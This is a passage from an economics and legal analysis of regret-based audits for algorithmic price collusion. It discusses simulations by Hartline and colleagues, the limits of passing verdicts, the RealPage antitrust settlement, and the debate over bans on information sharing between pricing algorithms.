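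There is also evidence that cartels depend on punishment, as Cyrenne's and Harrington's models assume. Some Japanese cities introduced minimum prices, which weaken punishment by limiting how far bids can fall in a price war. Chassang and Kawai report that bids then fell and more firms entered in auctions that were probably collusive. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that prices also fell when subjective quality scores made it harder for a cartel to control who won. They infer that the cartel had been charging about as much as its members' temptation to cheat allowed. Even a small extra punishment would matter to such a cartel.

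### Which error vanishes

The safe-test argument requires the probability of a false failure to vanish but puts no limit on false passes, so a test that passes everyone counts as safe. Under the regret audit's limit theorem with shrinking test levels, false passes also stop. That theorem covers a single log as it grows, whereas Ortner and colleagues compare separate games, each with only one test, though the test date may be random.

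The published regret audit is nearly safe even at a constant level α. As the error margin shrinks, more of the gap between the target $r$ and the passing limit $2r$ protects a good seller against overestimates. In the five-price example, the bound on the probability of a false failure is 0.025 at 244 million rounds and less than one in a billion at 500 million. The level α still matters for false passes, because the error margin for a seller just above $2r$ shrinks along with the typical error.

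A seller that best responds must also explore other prices to pass the regret audit, because the regulator sees only that seller's transcript. The auction regulator sees every bid, so it doesn't need random prices or a record of probabilities. Sealed bids also prevent rivals from matching a price cut within the same round.

The regret audit is also safe only when a seller's unit cost stays roughly constant, whereas the tests by Chassang and colleagues allow for unobserved conditions that change over time.

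### What a proof for a continuing audit would have to show

If there is only one test and it is far off, a member can cheat on the cartel, keep the profit and start with a clean record when the examined period begins. A continuing audit examines every period, so a member that leaves the cartel still has its collusive rounds in the log.

A proof would therefore have to compare the future fines a member can expect if it leaves with those it can expect if it stays. Write $V$ for future profits before fines and $P$ for expected future fines, both discounted. A member stays only if

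$$V_{\text{stay}}-P_{\text{stay}}\ge V_{\text{leave}}-P_{\text{leave}}.$$

If leaving never adds more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ to expected fines, then $V_{\text{stay}}\ge V_{\text{leave}}-\varepsilon$, and even without the regulator, members would have almost as much reason to stay. The proof would have to show that this bound holds for the most profitable ways of leaving after every relevant history.

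Calibrated regret over the whole log is never higher than the weighted average of a seller's regret before and after it leaves the cartel. A seller that leaves and prices well therefore brings this average down, and algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret achieve this however harshly the seller's rivals retaliate. The seller's regret may be high for a while as its algorithm learns, which matters most if the cartel had kept that regret just below the limit. The seller must also be able to explore without losing money, so none of its price levels should be below its cost.

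Unknown costs can reverse this result. The seller in the earlier example of drifting costs can charge 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. If its cost instead stays at zero, charging 0.7 as a cartel member earns it 0.04 less per round than charging 0.5 would. But if the regulator considers a cost of 0.4 plausible, the seller appears to have no regret, because 0.7 would be its best price at that cost. If the seller then leaves the cartel and charges 0.5 for equally long, no single cost explains both prices, and its plausible regret rises to 0.01. With a target of 0.0095, a precise audit could fail the seller for leaving, even though it would have passed if it had stayed. Harrington described this effect, although the collusion the audit detects is real.

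A regulator could reduce this risk by using short windows, which soon drop the collusive rounds, or by offering leniency. The US Department of Justice already offers leniency to cartel members who come forward, and a regulator could similarly exempt rounds that a seller reports before it fails the test.

Rivals can also use the risk of a false failure as a threat. If the audit imposes one fine and limits the lifetime probability of a false failure to 2.5 percent, a fine of ten years' profit adds at most three months' profit to an honest seller's expected punishment. Lowering that probability to 0.025 percent reduces the addition to about a day's profit and requires only moderately more data. But these limits are calculated at the start of the audit, and a seller's risk can rise later. In the betting version, where a test fails a seller once the evidence reaches 20 dollars, a seller whose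 evidence has reached 10 dollars by bad luck may have a 50 percent chance of failing. A proof would have to show that such histories are too rare to support a cartel, or the regulator would have to keep the running evidence secret.

The "undecided" verdict causes no problem if it carries no penalty. Rivals cannot widen a seller's error margin, because it depends on the seller's own exploration. But if undecided sellers faced restrictions, a seller that left a cartel could be restricted for years because of its mixed record, while those that stayed in the cartel passed the tests.

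Both the danger and the benefit may be smaller in fast markets. At one round per second and an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a seller loses less than two billionths of the value of its profit by waiting one round. Sellers that patient can probably sustain the monopoly price without a regulator's help, so an added threat would help them little. They are also far from the point at which a safe test makes a cartel unravel. The audit would weaken the cartel mainly by limiting regret, which forces its members to choose prices at which none could gain much by undercutting. This reasoning applies to owners who choose their software with fines in mind. A program that learns only from its sales does not respond to a fine unless its owner counts the fine as a loss.

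## What a passing verdict establishes

More data make the audit's estimate more accurate, but a pass can mislead even when the estimate is exact. The audit covers one seller and uses the cost most favourable to that seller among those the regulator considers possible. A colluding seller therefore passes if one of those costs would justify its prices, even if its true cost is lower. A seller that prices well also passes, even if an unaudited rival is keeping prices high across the market.

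### Collusion that looks like high costs

In their 2025 simulation, Hartline and colleagues used the two-seller market with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and let each seller choose among 19 prices, from 0.05 to 0.95. Both sellers used the memoryless kind of Q-learning that Banchio and Skrzypacz had studied, learned from profits calculated at their true costs, and posted a random price with probability 0.01. Each of the 100 runs lasted a million rounds.

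In most runs, prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65. The most profitable equilibrium with these price levels has prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 earned 0.169 per round, compared with 0.159 in that equilibrium, and Seller 2 earned 0.122, compared with 0.114.

Hartline and colleagues then estimated Seller 1's regret at different assumed costs. It was about 0.012 at the true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator that knew the true cost would flag this seller, but one that thought 0.3 plausible would not.

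The difference comes from the market's demand formula. The table shows how much Seller 1 could gain per round by changing its price from 0.60 while its rival charges 0.65.

| Assumed unit cost | Best price for Seller 1 | Gain over charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0061 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0031 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

Overstating the cost by 0.05 halves the seller's regret, and stating any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31 eliminates it. The published estimates are higher because they include losses from exploration and noise tends to inflate the gain from the best-looking substitute. Hartline and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated regret from the true demand, so better estimates of demand would not help.

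A million rounds would also be far too few for the audit. Each of the 19 prices had an exploration probability of only about 0.0005. A passing limit of 0.006 corresponds to a target of 0.003, for which the published sample-size theorem requires about 2.5 quadrillion rounds at a test level of 0.05. The safer version of the formula requires four times as many. After a million rounds, the error margin is about 150, so every seller would fail. The comparison with the 0.006 limit leaves this margin out, so it shows what a regulator would conclude with enough data, not how the test would perform on a million rounds.

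Using the continuing audit's variance limits and separate margins would reduce the number of rounds needed for a single verdict to roughly 270 billion. That is still 270,000 times the length of the simulation, mainly because the programs explored so little.

Hartline and colleagues distinguish these sellers from one that deliberately enters an inflated cost into its software. They count only the first case as algorithmic collusion, though both can produce the same prices. They suggest requiring third-party pricing programs to log the costs that users enter. The log would expose the simulated Seller 1, whose program used a cost of 0.1. To catch a seller that entered a false 0.3, the regulator would have to compare the log with invoices.

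### Why every seller needs an audit

A pass means that a seller responded well to its rivals' prices. Those prices may be far from competitive, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) shows for a market with two sellers and no costs. In this market, the cheaper seller serves all of a fixed demand, and no price can exceed 1. Competition would push the price close to zero.

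The first seller commits to a learning algorithm with vanishing regret. The second then chooses a strategy, which can be as simple as drawing every price from one fixed distribution. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers' revenues reach a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. The fractions in the proofs are small, but numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 2/e, or about 74 percent, of the monopoly price. Similar results hold in a market where the more expensive seller keeps some of its customers.

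A simple strategy shows where that number can come from. Suppose the second seller charges exactly 1 in 37 percent of rounds. In the others, it draws a price between 0.37 and 1, so that its price exceeds any level $x$ in that range with probability $1/(ex)$. The learner then earns the same amount whatever price it picks in this range:

$$x\cdot\frac{1}{ex}=\frac1e\approx0.37 .$$

The second seller can change the distribution very slightly so that the learner earns the most by charging the highest prices. The learner then settles on a price just below 1, each seller earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

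The learner would pass an audit with enough data, since no other price would have earned it noticeably more. The second seller would fail. It could have earned almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its calibrated regret is about 0.63. But if it undercut regularly, the learner would lower its prices too, so the second seller has good reason to keep its own prices high.

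Hartline and colleagues reply that they want to exclude collusive outcomes, whatever their cause, and that catching the second seller is enough. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also conclude that it matters that both sellers meet the standard.

The reply depends on the audit covering the second seller. A law that applied only to learning algorithms would exempt that seller, because it draws prices from a fixed distribution and does not learn. Exemptions for small firms, or for firms that set prices by hand, could create the same gap. If the regulator audits only some sellers, it should not treat their passes as evidence that the market is competitive.

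Even if every seller passes, prices may be well above cost. In the simulated market, Seller 1's cost is 0.1 and its equilibrium price is 0.50, simply because there are only two sellers and their goods differ. Sellers may also still be coordinating. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that, under some conditions, regret audits cannot distinguish one form of coordinated bidding from honest noise.

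### Two legal rules for a failed audit

US antitrust courts treat some business practices, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they do not investigate the practice's effects. They judge other practices under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court introduced in *Standard Oil* in 1911, by examining their purpose, effects and market context. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the range of practices that are illegal per se.

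Hartline and colleagues propose a per se rule under which failing the audit is itself the offence. They argue that this rule would not harm the market, because every seller can obtain an algorithm that passes. They also classify San Francisco's 2024 ban on automated rent-setting as a per se rule, but they say it excludes even programs that would make the market more competitive. They classify a proposal by Chassang and Ortner as a per se rule too. It would require each seller to attach a monitoring program that keeps the regret of its pricing algorithm low.

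The regulator applies the rule of reason when it investigates costs. Suppose it first accepts any cost from 0.1 to 0.3, and the simulated Seller 1 passes. If an investigation then shows that the cost cannot exceed 0.15, the regulator can recalculate the seller's regret from the same log. The error bounds cover every cost in the original range at once, so narrowing the range later does not weaken the guarantee, though widening it would require new bounds.

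The per se rule makes cases cheaper and more predictable, but the regulator has to choose the cost range in advance. Colluding sellers pass if the range is too wide, and an honest seller may fail if the range leaves out its true cost. It seems sensible to use the audit with a wide range as a per se rule, and to investigate a seller's costs when it passes only because of an unusually high cost.

Courts cannot apply either version under existing federal law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement and a failed audit does not prove one. A legislature would have to make failing the audit an offence.

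### How much weight each verdict could carry

Until then, a failed audit could serve only as supporting evidence, because it does not reveal why the seller passed up profit.

Sethi, who argues that the Sherman Act already covers algorithmic collusion, proposes a different test for each kind of case. If firms have programmed fixed rules into their own software, experts can look for those rules in the code. If the programs learn, a court can run them in a simulated market and check whether they reward high prices and punish low ones. If rivals share a pricing service, the court can check whether their average price rises as more of them subscribe.

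A regret audit cannot replace any of these tests. It could flag the memoryless programs in the 2025 simulation, but a court looking for reward and punishment would find none in them. A failed audit would therefore be most useful as a reason to open an investigation and demand the seller's code and cost records.

How much a pass lowers the probability of collusion depends on how many colluding sellers charge prices that a plausible cost would justify. Suppose 10 of 100 sellers collude, and a higher plausible cost would justify the prices of 5 of them. With unlimited data, only the other 5 would fail the audit. Colluders would then make up 5 of the 95 sellers that pass, or about 5 percent, compared with 10 percent of all sellers. Further audits with the same cost range would pass the same 5 colluders.

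In their 2026 paper, Hartline and colleagues suggest safe harbours that would protect a firm from liability if its algorithm passes statistical tests. Because the audit covers only one run, that protection should apply only to the seller and period audited. It also should not override direct evidence of an agreement. If two firms fix their prices by email and a generous cost range lets both pass, they have still made an illegal agreement.

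An undecided verdict should count neither for nor against a seller that has explored and kept records as required, because a court cannot infer anything about the seller's conduct from a log that is too short.

### What current laws and settlements require

California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. New York's covers residential rents, while California's applies across industries. Both target software that draws on data from competing firms, and neither requires sellers to pass a statistical test. Hartline and colleagues group the two laws with complete bans on algorithms. That grouping seems too broad, since a firm may still use its own program with its own data.

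The best-known US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords shared confidential data through the software, which then aligned their rents. Some of its features treated price rises and cuts differently. For example, recommendations could go above a ceiling based on competitors' data but not below the corresponding floor.

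RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge has since approved the settlement, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May. Its terms appear in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025):

- With limited exceptions, RealPage may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when its software recommends a rent.
- It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
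- Limits on daily price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject recommendations.
- RealPage may not offer landlords incentives to accept its recommendations.

The judgment lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four. A monitor serves for three years, a term the government can extend by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the code, examine how RealPage trains its models, interview staff and report to the government every year. RealPage must also appoint a compliance officer, who regularly audits certain software features and uses of data. Once the monitor leaves, the government can still inspect the company's records and code, and RealPage must continue to certify its compliance each year.

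These checks continue for years, but they examine data, software and meetings. None of them tests whether the resulting rents are competitive. RealPage could comply fully while landlords' rents stayed above competitive levels for some other reason.

A regret audit would be hard to add because landlords make few sales. If each lease counts as one round, a landlord that signs 10,000 leases a year would need 200 years to produce the 2 million rounds that even the refined five-price audit requires. Apartments and tenants also vary much more than the items in a typical online shop, and costs would change many times over those 200 years.

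Renters also filed class actions in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). North Carolina's own case was still active after the federal judgment, WSOC-TV reported.

Britain has come closer to recommending regular tests. In March 2026, the UK Competition and Markets Authority said businesses should understand and test their AI systems and audit their input data and statistical methods, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin. This advice does not set a limit on regret or require a verdict on prices.

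EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as express agreements. Goodwin notes that the law does not cover programs that arrive at high prices independently, without any human agreement or awareness. None of these US, UK or EU rules requires an ongoing statistical test of whether a seller's prices are competitive.

### The dispute over information bans

The laws and settlements mostly restrict information, and some proposals go further. According to Hartline and colleagues, a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025 would ban communication channels between algorithms. In their July 2026 paper, they argue that banning all implicit information exchange would interfere with learning.

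The paper calls information valuable if using it earns a player more than any single fixed action would. A simplified version of the proof uses three actions with these payoffs per round:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the game | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half of the game | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner does not know that conditions will change and must avoid calibrated regret whatever happens, so it has to play action 1 in the first half. In the second half, it can play action 1 in at most half of the rounds. If it continued for longer, its losses would exceed its earlier gains, and it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It has to play action 2 in the remaining rounds, because action 2 earns more than action 3 in the second half.

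Overall, the learner earns at least 0.25 per round, while the best single action earns zero. Its choices therefore reflect valuable information about the changing conditions, even though nobody sent it a message. The full proof replaces these changing conditions with a second learner that adjusts gradually, as many standard learning algorithms do.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case game may not represent typical markets. They also do not defend every kind of information exchange and call for closer scrutiny of shared software vendors, common price recommendations and services that pool competitors' sensitive data.

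Those who favour restrictions are mostly concerned with these services. The Department of Justice starts from the principle that firms should not base their prices on insights from competitors' confidential data. When rival landlords use one model that draws on all their data, they no longer make independent pricing decisions. The UK regulator similarly argues that sharing sensitive data makes it easier for rivals to predict one another and coordinate. In February 2026, it opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared such data through a hotel data service.

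These restrictions are also practical, because a monitor can check which data enter a program without estimating demand or costs, and can act before buyers have paid high prices for years.

The 2026 theorem does little to weaken this case, because its learners use only their own payoffs, and RealPage's customers may still use their own records and publicly available rents. The theorem is a much stronger objection to laws requiring algorithms to be independent of one another in every respect, because ordinary learning makes each seller's prices depend on what its rivals have done.

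Data restrictions also have a serious gap. The Q-learning sellers in the 2025 simulation reached supracompetitive prices without sharing confidential data or using a common vendor, so they would have complied with the RealPage terms throughout. A regret audit could detect such sellers if they made enough sales and the regulator knew their costs well enough. Landlords sign too few leases for that audit, so data restrictions are more practical in rental markets.
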